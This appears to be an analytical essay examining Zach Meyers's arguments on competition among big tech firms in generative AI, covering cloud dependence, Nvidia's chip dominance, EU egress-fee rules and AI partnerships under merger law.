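# Zach Meyers on competition and big tech in generative AI

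## Meyers's case for rivalry among large firms

Zach Meyers is a competition-policy analyst and the director of research at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. He was previously assistant director of the Centre for European Reform (CER), another think tank, and has more than ten years' experience as a competition and regulatory lawyer, according to CERRE's profile page *Zach Meyers*. In his work on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, he argues that competition authorities should make the large technology firms that supply, fund and build it compete hard against one another. He thinks trying to keep those firms out would probably backfire.

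Meyers makes this argument in four texts. *How Europe can make the most of AI* (Meyers and Springford, 2023), a CER policy brief, treats competition as one of several conditions for European businesses to benefit from the technology. *Big tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* (Meyers, May 2024), a short CER paper, focuses on this argument alone. Meyers then wrote two longer papers at CERRE with Marc Bourreau, an economist at Télécom Paris. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, June 2025) assesses how competitive the sector is, and *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?* (Meyers and Bourreau, July 2025) discusses remedies.

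Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to both 2025 papers, as were two regulators, Arcep in France and BIPT in Belgium. Amazon and Microsoft have an interest in the findings because they are two of the three cloud companies whose position the papers assess. CERRE says that its research meets strict standards of academic independence and that the views are the authors' alone. Meyers had already made the papers' central claim in May 2024, at a different institute.

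### The supply chain, and two ways to measure competition

The AI supply chain has several layers. The bottom layer is accelerator chips, which run many operations in parallel. Nvidia is the dominant supplier. Cloud companies install these chips in data centres and rent out the computing power ("accelerated compute" in the CERRE papers). The three largest, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google, are known as hyperscalers. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral use this computing power to train foundation models, which are general models that they or others can adapt to many tasks. They also need it whenever a model answers a query, which is called inference. The top layer is applications, such as chatbots, AI features in search engines and contract-drafting tools for lawyers. Some firms work at nearly every layer. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains Gemini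 and can use it in its own search engine.

How competitive all this looks depends on whether the analysis is static or dynamic. A static analysis examines a market's current shares, prices and margins. A dynamic analysis examines rivalry to create or displace markets, including how much firms are investing, how radical their innovations are, and how uncertain the outcome is. In Bloomberg's *Protecting consumers is not anti-growth* (2025), Meyers contrasted the textbook monopolist, who enjoys a quiet life and overcharges, with technology firms that compete on investment and innovation.

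In the June paper, Meyers and Bourreau list five markers of dynamic competition: firms make big, radical bets rather than just adding to existing services, newcomers can raise money as well as incumbents, rivals keep leapfrogging each other, prices start below cost, and customers are still working out what they need. AI developers meet all five. The paper's example of leapfrogging is Anthropic's Claude 3, which on its launch in March 2024 beat Google's Gemini on tests of undergraduate-level knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

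Most of these markers, including heavy investment, free products and a changing leader, would also appear in a market on its way to a single winner. Meyers points out that many digital markets were once fiercely contested, with Yahoo in the lead for a time, before one or two companies became entrenched. The markers are therefore good evidence that firms are competing now, but much weaker evidence that the competition will last.

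The 2025 papers reserve the dynamic yardstick for fast-growing sectors where most potential customers are not yet served. Meyers had already warned, in *Competition policy must reflect Europe's reality, not its aspirations* (2024), that bending EU competition law to promote innovation could bring American-style higher prices without the benefits.

### From cheap AI to fierce rivalry

The argument starts from productivity, which has barely grown for years in services, the sector that makes up about 70 per cent of the European economy. AI might change that, but only if ordinary businesses use it, and Meyers and Springford noted that just 8 per cent of EU enterprises did in 2021. For adoption to spread, AI has to be cheap, good and easy to get. In a healthy market, an innovator earns high profits for a while, then competitors catch up, prices fall, and the gains pass to everyone else. In several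 digital markets, competitors never caught up and the gains did not spread in this way, and Meyers and Springford think large technology firms kept too much of the benefit.

Meyers blames entrenchment for what went wrong there. A successful firm collects more feedback from its users, improves faster, and gets so far ahead that rivals stop trying. Or a few firms each build an ecosystem that customers rarely leave, as with the iPhone and Android. The strongest companies may then find it easier to coexist than to attack each other. His example is the money Google pays Apple to make Google the default search engine on iPhones, which he thinks has probably given Apple less reason to build a search engine of its own. Apple is one of the few companies with the money to challenge Google in search, so the example shows that large rivals don't always help consumers, and can even harm them, if they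 have a reason not to compete.

Meyers therefore tells authorities to worry less about a firm's size and more about whether its advantage can sustain itself. Temporary dominance can be a fair reward for a risky innovation. Large firms also have things a challenger needs, including capital and existing users. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, Google hurried out AI models of its own. Meyers doubts that anyone could seriously challenge Google in search without the resources of a firm like Microsoft. But he conceded in 2024 that Microsoft's attempts to steer Windows users to Bing had had little success. The episode is thus a success by the dynamic measure, because Google had to respond, but close to a failure by the static one.

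Meyers's last and most distinctive argument is that large firms invest and stay open largely because they do not know which business models will succeed, so authorities should focus on "preserving that uncertainty". Meyers and Bourreau argue that if chatbots replace search engines and operating systems as people's main way into the digital world, each hyperscaler has more to fear from a competitor owning that entry point than it has to gain from a long-shot attempt to own it alone. It will therefore fund several developers, host other firms' models and support open platforms, mostly as insurance.

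The argument is clever, but an authority cannot make firms uncertain about where the sector is heading, though it can make it easier for customers to switch providers. In 2024 Meyers proposed making it easy to switch between AI services, letting businesses move between clouds and models, and stopping cloud companies from cutting off start-ups that become too disruptive. The June paper acknowledges that firms' incentives may change once the sector's direction becomes clear. The protection that uncertainty gives competition would then fade just as one firm starts to win.

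### Why the winner might not take all

Meyers and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that one supplier will inevitably dominate AI. If that were inevitable, there would be little point in nurturing rivalry.

A service has network effects when it becomes more attractive as more people use it, as a social network does. Meyers and Bourreau see no significant network effects in accelerated compute and only uncertain ones in AI models. A person gains little directly from a stranger using the same chatbot.

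Costs are also moving from training to use. If training a model costs F, answering one query costs c, and the firm handles q queries, then its average cost per query is F/q + c. A large F favours the firm with the most customers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training costs $1 billion, each query costs one cent, and one firm handles 100 billion queries while its rival handles 10 billion. The big firm's average cost is 2 cents and the small firm's is 11. If training falls to $100 million and the cost of a query rises to 2 cents, the averages become 2.1 cents and 3 cents, and the small firm can compete again. The authors think the industry is moving in this direction, as developers spend less on initial training and more on fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and on letting models reason at length before they answer. More expensive queries do little for the small firm,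 however, unless training also gets cheaper.

Open models are the third reason. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, others can build on them without paying for the training. Meyers and Springford cited a Stanford team that built a language model on top of Meta's LLaMA for $600. The fourth reason is that a large "teacher" model can produce training examples for a smaller "student", which then achieves much of the teacher's performance at a fraction of the cost. Meyers and Bourreau think this partly explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong model so cheaply.

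The last two reasons both depend on what leading developers permit. A developer can stop publishing weights, or forbid customers to train rival models on its outputs. The June paper accepts that the sector might end up with a few "master" models on which everybody else depends. Yet Meyers and Bourreau would often let a developer impose such limits, because a firm may stop investing if its competitors rely on its work. That is reasonable on its own terms, but it means that two of the four safeguards could lawfully disappear. Rivals would still have the models already released, which nobody can recall, but those models age quickly.

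The authors acknowledge other weak points, including a feedback loop. Developers use people's reactions to a model's answers to improve it, so the most popular service could pull away from the rest, much as some analysts think Google did in search. The June paper calls the evidence equivocal and notes that the gains from additional feedback seem to shrink, but allows that the effect "could prove very significant". A service that knows a user's history also gives that user better answers, which makes it harder to leave. Here the authors do want early action. They propose that, while no firm is dominant and has a lot to lose, the industry agree on tools for moving a user's history to a competitor.

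AI developers also face financial pressure. In 2023 OpenAI was reportedly losing about $700,000 a day on running ChatGPT, and two years later Meyers and Bourreau still wrote that few if any AI developers were profitable. Investors will not fund losses forever, so some developers will close, some will sell themselves to larger firms, and others will raise prices or carry advertising. Meyers and Bourreau would sometimes prefer a takeover to a closure. This is sensible in a single case, but if such takeovers happened often enough they would produce the consolidation that Meyers and Bourreau think is avoidable.

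A firm may also give its technology away to gain scale, then restrict access once rivals have fallen behind. Meyers and Springford saw evidence of this in other technology markets, but the July report finds limited evidence of it in AI and recommends only monitoring. The 2023 brief does, however, contain one precedent. OpenAI began as a non-profit committed to publishing its software but later stopped doing so, which Meyers and Springford attributed to the cost of competing.

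### From "too early to judge" to a positive assessment

Meyers became more confident about competition in generative AI over two years. In September 2023 he and Springford headed their conclusion on competition "Too early to judge". They wrote that competition was intense, but that nobody could yet measure the barriers to entry or the economies of scale. By May 2024 Meyers saw little reason for authorities to force radical changes. In July 2025 he and Bourreau gave "a positive assessment" of competition in the sector.

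New facts explain some of the change. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had counted 330 foundation models by early 2024, and a year later the CERRE papers referred to thousands. DeepSeek had emerged unexpectedly, specialised cloud companies had found investors, and several official inquiries had ended without intervention.

The authors also changed how they treat uncertainty. In 2023, they took uncertainty about how the market would develop as a reason to withhold judgement. In 2025, they took it as a sign of strong competition, because firms that are unsure of the outcome keep investing. Even the two CERRE papers, published about two weeks apart, differ on this. The June paper says authorities cannot assume consolidation is "inevitable", while the July report, citing the same falling costs, interdependent models and open models, says they should not assume it is "likely". The evidence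 in the papers supports the first claim much better than the second.

### The opposing case

Economists who expect concentration usually begin with the cost of training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several.

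Bertin Martens developed the point in Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024). He wrote that training is a fixed cost and that it was growing exponentially, with no sign of diminishing returns. Meta was reportedly assembling 350,000 Nvidia chips at around $30,000 each, a system worth more than $10 billion, and a few more years of similar growth would lead to a trillion-dollar installation. Only the very largest firms could keep up, and even they might have to share. Martens accepted that about two thirds of foundation models were open, but the best ones were not, and weaker models produce weaker applications. On this view, competition is intense below the frontier and authorities have little to do there, while start-ups at the frontier must make deals with one of the largest firms.

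Martens's conclusion is almost the reverse of Meyers's. If costs kept rising, he thought, collaboration might have to take precedence over competition, even among the giants, with agreed rules for sharing computing infrastructure. Progress would then require the peaceful coexistence that Meyers fears. The brief dates from July 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough, and Meyers and Bourreau cite a later one by Martens, from March 2025, to support their claim that developers were moving away from ever-larger training runs. His 2024 forecast is therefore best read as conditional on frontier training continuing to get more expensive, which would favour large firms over small ones.

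Anti-monopoly campaigners object instead to the power of the largest firms. In CounterPunch's *It's Not Too Late to Stop the Monopolization of AI*, writers from the Open Markets Institute, a US advocacy group, argue that a handful of corporations already control smartphones, search, shopping and social networking, and are using their money and infrastructure to "exclude or co-opt competitors" in AI. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, have described AI development as "foundationally reliant" on the same companies' resources, among which they count data, computing power and political standing. On this account, rivalry between Google and Microsoft does little to address the problem, since the same small group stays in charge whichever of them wins. Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* calls for breaking up monopolistic firms and regulating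 cloud computing as a public utility.

Meyers's answer to this is weaker than one might expect. He calls the exclusion of big technology firms unrealistic, "at least absent a more interventionist government policy", but Open Markets wants exactly such a policy. He gives good reasons why competition authorities, with their present powers, should not aim for a market without big technology firms, but he mostly does not address whether governments should create different powers.

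### Testing the premises

The fall in AI prices supports Meyers's case. In 2023 Meyers and Springford cited an estimate that the cost of training a model drops by roughly 60 per cent a year, and the price of using a model of any given ability has fallen steeply since then. A European business that wants to automate its paperwork now has the cheap, widely available AI that Meyers argues for.

These price falls do not settle the dispute with Martens, because they are for a fixed level of ability, while his barrier is the cost of building the next and better model. The two can move in opposite directions for years. The Stargate Project, which OpenAI announced with the cloud company Oracle in January 2025, gives a hint of what building frontier models requires. It is a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. Meyers and Bourreau cite it to show that hyperscalers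 are not the only possible suppliers of computing power. It supports Martens's argument at least as well, since the sum is about fifty times the value of the Meta system he had used to show how high the barrier was. Not all of that money will go on training, but very few start-ups could raise anything like it.

Open-weight models are still a real source of competitive pressure, but not quite in the way Meyers described. In 2024 he counted on Meta, which has no large cloud business to protect, to keep models open. Since then, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become some of the most prominent publishers of open-weight models, and Europe's access to strong open models now depends heavily on Chinese companies' strategies. In the June paper, Meyers and Bourreau warned that geopolitical rivalry might lead Europe to disregard the competitive pressure from Chinese developers,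 a warning that now looks shrewd. But Alibaba, whose Qwen model was classed as "somewhat open" in the 2023 brief, launched Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 without releasing the weights. This fits the pattern the June paper described among the largest developers, which publish smaller models and keep their most advanced ones to themselves.

The growth of the independent developers is the strongest evidence against the prediction that the old giants would absorb everything. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $10 billion, and OpenAI had passed 100 million users within a year of launching ChatGPT, as Bruegel noted. Neither can usefully be called a start-up any more. If feedback loops and personal histories do bind people to a service, the effect should appear first at the most popular chatbot, and Meyers and Bourreau's case for letting users take their histories elsewhere gets stronger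 as that chatbot grows. They wanted the industry to agree on the tools before any company had as much to lose as OpenAI now does.

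## Dependence on cloud providers and Nvidia

Competition among large technology firms does little to help an AI developer that cannot choose between suppliers of computing power. Most developers rent this power from cloud companies, which can spread the cost of expensive chips over many customers because developers don't train models every day. Meyers and Bourreau think renting has made it much easier to enter the industry. When they wrote in June 2025, only a few developers, such as Meta and Samsung, seemed big enough to run their own chips economically. Public supercomputers are often available only temporarily, which may be enough to train a model but not to serve customers with it.

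Meyers and Bourreau analyse accelerated compute separately from general cloud computing, where several European authorities have found problems. They see more new entrants in accelerated compute, possibly lower barriers to entry, and suppliers that specialise in AI. Customers that build foundation models also usually know far more about computing than a retailer that moves its accounts to the cloud.

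### How much choice developers have

According to the June paper, the three hyperscalers hold about 75 per cent of the public cloud market and host almost all new AI projects on public clouds, which Meyers and Bourreau call a potential concern. *Dynamic Competition in the Cloud* (Biglaiser, Crémer and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower combined global share of 63 per cent for the end of 2025, with Amazon at 28 per cent, Microsoft at 21 and Google at 14. None of these figures is for accelerated compute alone. The case for treating it as a separate market therefore lacks the most important figure, each supplier's share of the computing power that AI developers buy.

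Meyers and Bourreau contrast these shares with the growth of specialists such as CoreWeave, Lambda Labs and Nebius. These companies design their data centres for AI, with faster connections between chips, and can offer better value to developers that do not need a general cloud company to manage their work. OpenAI, despite its close ties to Microsoft, agreed to an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave, and Microsoft has itself relied on CoreWeave for capacity. The specialists are clearly useful, but one that rents capacity to a hyperscaler is only partly its rival because it is also its supplier.

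Hyperscalers also have an advantage that specialists can't easily copy, because they can use much of the same land, electricity and buildings for ordinary cloud services if demand for AI disappoints. Meyers and Bourreau answer that demand for both kinds of computing is growing fast enough for entrants to benefit as well. That is true during a boom, but being able to switch to ordinary cloud services matters most when the boom ends.

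The June paper also lists which of five cloud companies (the hyperscalers, Oracle and CoreWeave) 13 AI developers use. Eight use more than one, and Meyers and Bourreau infer that many are trying to avoid lock-in, where leaving a supplier is too expensive. But 11 of the 13 use at least one hyperscaler, and seven use only hyperscalers from the list. Only OpenAI and the research group EleutherAI use CoreWeave. The list omits developers' own data centres and public supercomputers, so developers may be freer than it suggests. It also doesn't show how much each developer buys from each supplier, so one that did 95 per cent of its computing on one cloud and the rest on another would count as using two.

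Large firms without a big cloud business have their own reasons to resist the hyperscalers. Meta has released models that run on any cloud, and Apple has worked on models that run largely on the user's device. Nvidia has gone further by investing in CoreWeave and giving smaller clouds early access to new chips, which keeps its customer base diverse. Some of them, along with Microsoft and Google, reportedly received its H100 chip before Amazon did. These smaller clouds therefore owe part of their success to Nvidia, which has a stronger position in the supply chain than any hyperscaler.

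### Nvidia's dominance

The European Commission examined Nvidia's position when the company bought Run:ai, which makes software for allocating work among chips. In its decision of 20 December 2024, which Meyers and Bourreau summarise in their July report, the Commission concluded that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in the worldwide market for discrete GPUs for data centres. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the main type of accelerator chip, and discrete ones are separate from a computer's central processor.

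Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of this market by value in 2024 and more than 70 per cent by volume. If the shares had been exactly 90 and 70 per cent, its average chip would have sold for nearly four times as much as its competitors'. Better chips may explain some of that gap. But the Commission also found that Nvidia's profit margins were rising and that its share had stayed stable while the market tripled from 2022 to 2023. Customers wanted other suppliers, but few switched to them.

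Software is a large part of the reason. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a proprietary system and the only one fully compatible with them. Customers who switch to another make of chip have to rewrite software and retrain staff. The Commission thought even the hyperscalers needed too much computing power to replace Nvidia's chips with their own designs. It still allowed the Run:ai purchase because it did not think Nvidia could use Run:ai's software to shut out other GPU makers.

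Meyers and Bourreau accept that Nvidia will keep significant market power in the short term, but they call any broad intervention in chip design "premature". They object that the Commission's market definition left out the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft design for their own data centres, even though a developer that rents computing power can run its model on Google's chips in Google's cloud without buying a GPU. They also point to new chips from AMD and Intel, to start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, and to the shift from training to inference, where Nvidia's lead is smaller. They cite a Barclays forecast that Nvidia would supply almost all the chips for frontier training but only about half of those for inference. They add that DeepSeek got good performance by working directly with machine code instead of relying on CUDA's options. They concede that open alternatives to CUDA have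 so far fallen short of their potential, partly because chip makers implement them differently.

Large orders since then lend their view some support. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's chips, and OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting in the second half of 2026. Customers this large can pay for the engineering needed to move away from CUDA, but most developers cannot. Meyers and Bourreau set a stricter test, which is whether such alternatives constrain Nvidia's commercial behaviour. A fall in Nvidia's margins would be better evidence of that than large orders for a competitor's chips.

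Meyers and Bourreau call only broad intervention premature. They want authorities to examine particular practices on their merits, as those in France, the UK, the EU, the United States and China were doing in mid-2025. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. That case concerned conditions attached to an old merger, so it is weak evidence on whether Nvidia's prices or contracts harm AI developers. Judging by the evidence in the Run:ai decision, Meyers and Bourreau are right that nobody had shown a need to redesign the chip market, but they give rather too much weight to competitors that had barely reduced Nvidia's share.

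Their two reassurances are also in tension. They worry less about the hyperscalers because Nvidia supports smaller clouds, and less about Nvidia because the hyperscalers are designing chips. If those chips succeed, the smaller clouds will have to compete with clouds that no longer pay Nvidia's prices, and Google and Amazon might offer their chips mainly in their own data centres. If the chips fail, Nvidia stays dominant. Nvidia and the hyperscalers may both remain strong enough to check each other, but this isn't guaranteed.

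### Technical barriers to leaving a cloud

Even a developer with several potential suppliers may find it hard to leave its current one. Its engineers learn a particular cloud's tools, such as Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's SageMaker, and can need weeks or months to qualify on another's. Its software may need new code if the next cloud uses different chips. If it has fine-tuned a model with a cloud's proprietary tools, it may be able to use that model only through that cloud. This last barrier is a particular problem for the paper's argument, because many smaller clouds can run models but not train them, and they can't compete to run a model that its developer can't move.

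OpenAI needed at least 17 months to migrate to Microsoft's cloud, according to a US Federal Trade Commission report that Meyers and Bourreau cite. They argue that AI developers, as sophisticated customers, are more likely than others to consider barriers to switching before choosing a cloud. This foresight helps a developer negotiate a better first contract. But it doesn't make a later migration any faster, and OpenAI's was slow even though it is among the most sophisticated customers.

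Meyers and Bourreau think that rules set in advance may suit this problem better than competition law. Technical barriers arise at many companies, often as a by-product of useful new features, so there may be no dominant firm or anticompetitive plan to pursue. But they do not think the case for broad rules on accelerated compute is clear. Rules that make switching easier tend to make services more alike, and telecoms regulators imposed them mostly in markets that were already fairly standardised. Cloud companies also have an interest in helping customers leave their competitors. Google developed Kubernetes, a tool for running software across different clouds, and all three hyperscalers support open-source systems such as PyTorch. For now, Meyers and Bourreau would focus on making providers disclose which data customers can move and in what formats.

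### Cloud credits

Meyers and Bourreau regard cloud credits, which are allowances of free computing, as generally good for competition because they cut a start-up's costs and show that suppliers are competing for its business. Oracle, which is much smaller than the hyperscalers, also offers them. France's competition authority is not worried about ordinary free trials, but it doubts that an equally efficient smaller cloud provider could match the large support programmes that only the biggest providers offer to promising start-ups. Some programmes also give a start-up more credit if it uses the provider's proprietary products, which make it harder to switch providers later.

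Meyers and Bourreau recommend only that authorities keep monitoring credits. The EU has no specific rule on them, but France's 2024 SREN law, on security and regulation of the digital space, limits credits to one year and forbids exclusivity clauses. A year is still long enough for a start-up to build its product around one cloud's tools. A rule against tying extra credit to proprietary products would address the French authority's concern more directly, without limiting how much computing start-ups could accept.

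### Egress fees and the Data Act

Cloud companies typically let customers bring data in for free but charge an egress fee, which rises with the amount of data, when they take it out. Biglaiser and colleagues report that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found in 2023 that the hyperscalers' fees were five to ten times those of smaller rivals such as OVHcloud and Oracle. France's competition authority suspects that customers overlook a charge they might pay years later, and that high egress fees help large clouds offer low initial prices. Meyers and Bourreau say more research is needed on whether AI developers also overlook egress fees.

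Toulouse School of Economics' *Into the cloud* puts egress fees at a very small share of what users pay for cloud services. The fees can still do harm, because customers who are deterred from moving never pay them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority similarly says in *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* that actual spending on the fees is not enough to judge how they affect behaviour.

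In an invented example, a developer would save $240,000 by moving to another cloud, but would pay a $50,000 egress fee and $200,000 to re-engineer its software. Moving would cost more than it saves, so the developer stays. Without the fee, it would move and gain $40,000. If re-engineering cost $300,000, it would stay even without the fee. A ban on egress fees therefore helps customers who would switch if not for the fee, and technical barriers determine how many of them there are.

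The EU's Data Act deals with both kinds of cost. Since January 2024 it has limited switching charges, including egress fees, to what the switch costs the provider. From 12 January 2027 it will ban them, whether the customer moves to another cloud or to its own premises. For basic storage and computing, the old provider must help the customer achieve "functional equivalence" on the new service for features both services offer. Providers of more complex services must offer open interfaces free of charge and, where no common standard exists, let customers export their data in a machine-readable form. These duties apply to providers of every size.

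After the ban, customers must still pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*). Under draft guidance from the Dutch regulator ACM, providers can still charge a customer that uses two clouds side by side for data passing between them, though only at cost (Rijo, 2026, *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*). That exception matters in AI because many developers use several clouds. The law also covers only services that draw on a shared and elastic pool of computing resources. ACM would interpret doubtful cases broadly, but a developer's multi-year reservation of its own cluster of chips does not clearly qualify.

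Parts of the Data Act may still change, because the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend it and several other laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EU governments agreed on their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In early December, Nordqvist still gave 12 January as the date of the ban.

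The date the EU ban on switching fees takes effect may make little difference to customers of the largest clouds. Fierce Network's *The conversation about egress fees is far from over* reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already dropped egress fees for customers who leave altogether. They still charged for everyday transfers, and those fees could reach 10 to 15 per cent of a customer's bill. In France, the SREN law capped switching fees at cost until the EU ban takes effect, and the regulator Arcep decided that transferring a departing customer's data involves no additional cost.

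### Do economic models support the ban?

Meyers and Bourreau recommend applying the ban on egress fees, one of the few blanket rules they endorse. Some of the research they cite gives reasons against a ban. Providers that can't charge for transfers may charge more for storage or computing, which would hurt customers who rarely move data. Small clouds may also find it harder than large ones to absorb the cost. For these reasons, Manganelli and Schnurr, two of the cited researchers, would regulate egress fees instead of banning them.

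For theoretical support, Meyers and Bourreau rely mainly on a 2024 draft by Gary Biglaiser, Alexandre de Cornière, Jacques Crémer and Andrea Mantovani, which models a dominant cloud provider competing with a small one. In the model, a ban on egress fees benefits customers only if their other switching costs are not too high. It also reduces total welfare, the combined gains of customers and providers, because the dominant provider loses more than customers gain. Meyers and Bourreau conclude that the analysis "supports the decision to ban egress fees in Europe". It does if the aim is to help customers and switching is otherwise fairly easy, but their own account of technical barriers suggests that AI developers often find it hard to switch.

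The same four economists published a different version in June 2026, with support from a Microsoft grant. It has two equal clouds and two periods. Customers choose a cloud, their needs change, and some then find that the other one suits them better. Four quantities matter:

- *t* is what a customer loses by using the cloud least suited to its needs.
- *s* is the customer's own cost of switching, such as re-engineering.
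- *k* is what the transfer costs the old provider.
- *f* is the egress fee.

A switch benefits society when the better fit is worth more than *s* + *k*, but the customer compares the better fit with *s* + *f* and with the two clouds' prices. When the clouds can set any fee, they attract customers with low prices and raise them once leaving is expensive. The number of customers who switch is then only a third of the efficient number. With a cap on the fee, the share that switches is 1/2 − (*f* + *s*)/2*t*, which is efficient when *f* equals *k*. The table applies the model's formulas to three cases, with *t* = 1.

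| Provider's transfer cost (*k*) | Customer's switching cost (*s*) | Efficient share switching | Share with unregulated fees | Share with fees banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 20% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 20% | 6.7% | 20% |

In the top row, a ban causes too much switching but still comes closer to the efficient share than unregulated fees do. In the middle row, it causes so much excess switching that total welfare falls. A ban can likewise help or harm in the earlier example. If transferring the data costs the old provider $50,000, a ban leads the developer to make a move that saves it $240,000 but costs the two companies $250,000 in total. If the transfer costs almost nothing, the move is a clear gain.

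The bottom row therefore matters most for the European ban. If Arcep is right that transferring a departing customer's data costs nothing extra, *k* and the efficient fee are both zero. In this version, customers gain from any binding cap, including a complete ban, so it supports the European rule better than the draft that Meyers and Bourreau relied on. But its two clouds are equally strong, so it is a poor guide to how a ban would affect a small European cloud competing with Amazon.

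The new version also argues that the ban might achieve little. When other switching costs are already high, providers that can't charge customers for leaving may profit from making it harder to leave, for example by steering them towards proprietary tools. Biglaiser and colleagues therefore think the ban needs the Data Act's rules on compatibility between clouds to work alongside it. This is a problem for Meyers and Bourreau, who welcome the ban but hesitate over broad technical rules for accelerated compute.

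The other reason is long-term contracts. If a cloud provider can fix its prices for both periods in advance, it can make up for a lost egress fee by charging more at the start and less later, and a cap then has no effect on customers, profits or total welfare. Large AI developers sign such contracts. The economists mention a five-year, $300 billion agreement between OpenAI and Oracle. The ban is therefore likely to help a small developer that pays month by month more than the companies training the largest models.

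## Partnerships and the limits of merger control

Cloud contracts are often part of a wider deal in which the cloud company also invests in the developer. Meyers and Bourreau think these partnerships have generally improved competition, partly because the authorities that examined them found no problem that justified intervention. But most of those authorities ended their reviews before assessing whether the deals did any harm.

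### What the partners exchange

In these partnerships, the AI developer gets money and computing power, often at a discount. The cloud company gets a financial stake, a large customer and, in many cases, the right to sell or use the developer's models. The most detailed public account is the US Federal Trade Commission's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which drew on documents the companies had to hand over. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested.

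FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for deals in which a cloud company invests in a developer that must then buy its services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, the developer must spend the same amount on its services, and providing them costs $2.5 billion. The stake has in effect cost the cloud company $2.5 billion. The cloud company also keeps the data centres if the developer fails, and one such company noted internally that it could resell that capacity or use it itself.

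Meyers stressed in May 2024 that the terms of these partnerships vary a great deal. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, then worth $13 billion, required OpenAI to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively. Meyers described Microsoft as buying 49 per cent of OpenAI, but Microsoft held a capped claim on profits and had no right to appoint directors. Its investment in the French developer Mistral was only €15 million. According to Meyers, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was capped at 12 per cent. Anthropic had also taken money from Google, which he read as a sign that Anthropic was hedging its bets.

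### Why firms form partnerships

Meyers and Bourreau see the deals as part of the cloud companies' insurance against the failure of their own AI. Developers get more certain access to computing power, sometimes tailored to their needs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described this insurance in November 2023, when he said that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

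The documents quoted by the FTC support this account of the motive but make it look less good for competition. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Executives at a cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made little sense to pay for generative AI twice, given their investment in a partner. The first kind of insurance adds a competitor later, but in the second case the investment may have replaced a rival model the company would otherwise have built.

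Meyers also argued in 2024 that merger control had encouraged large firms to form partnerships, because authorities had started to block technology acquisitions, often for good reason. He added that decisions had become less predictable, which made it harder for start-ups to know how they could raise money quickly. His argument can't explain the largest deal, because Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, before either of the blocked deals he cites, Facebook's purchase of Giphy and Booking's of eTraveli. Some of the companies in the FTC study also had their own reasons for being unreceptive to a full acquisition.

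Meyers complained that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had asked for comments on several partnerships without explaining why it chose them, and that it was examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic but not Google's. The CMA began examining Google's investment a few months later. It explained how it had chosen when to examine Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership only when it published its full decision in April 2025, which was too late to help start-ups trying to raise money in 2024.

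### When a partnership counts as a merger

Under the EU Merger Regulation, the European Commission can review a deal only if it brings a lasting change in control, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company. The companies must also meet a turnover threshold. The main one requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each having more than €250 million in the EU. A young AI developer can be worth billions and still have too little revenue to qualify.

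UK law covers weaker forms of influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out three levels:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example through a veto or through control of something it needs.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy.
- A controlling interest is full legal control.

A move from a lower level of control to a higher one can count as a new merger. The deal must also pass a size test. Until the end of 2024, either the target's UK turnover had to exceed £70 million or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA generally has four months to act on a completed deal after the material facts become known.

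In January 2025 the UK raised the turnover threshold to £100 million and added another test. The CMA can now review a deal if one company has UK turnover above £350 million and a 33 per cent share of supply, provided the other has some link to the UK. The new test makes it easier to examine a cloud company's investment in a developer with little revenue, but it came too late for the deals that Meyers discussed.

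The Commission used to have another way to review small deals. From 2021 it encouraged national authorities to refer them under Article 22 of the Merger Regulation, even when those authorities had no power to review the deals themselves. It used this route to block the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by the gene-sequencing company Illumina. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from authorities that lacked this power.

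The ruling had an immediate effect in AI. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, and licensed its technology. The Commission considered this a merger, because Inflection's position in the market had in effect moved to Microsoft, but Inflection's turnover was too low for an ordinary review. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case, but they all withdrew their requests after the ruling, and the Commission closed the case.

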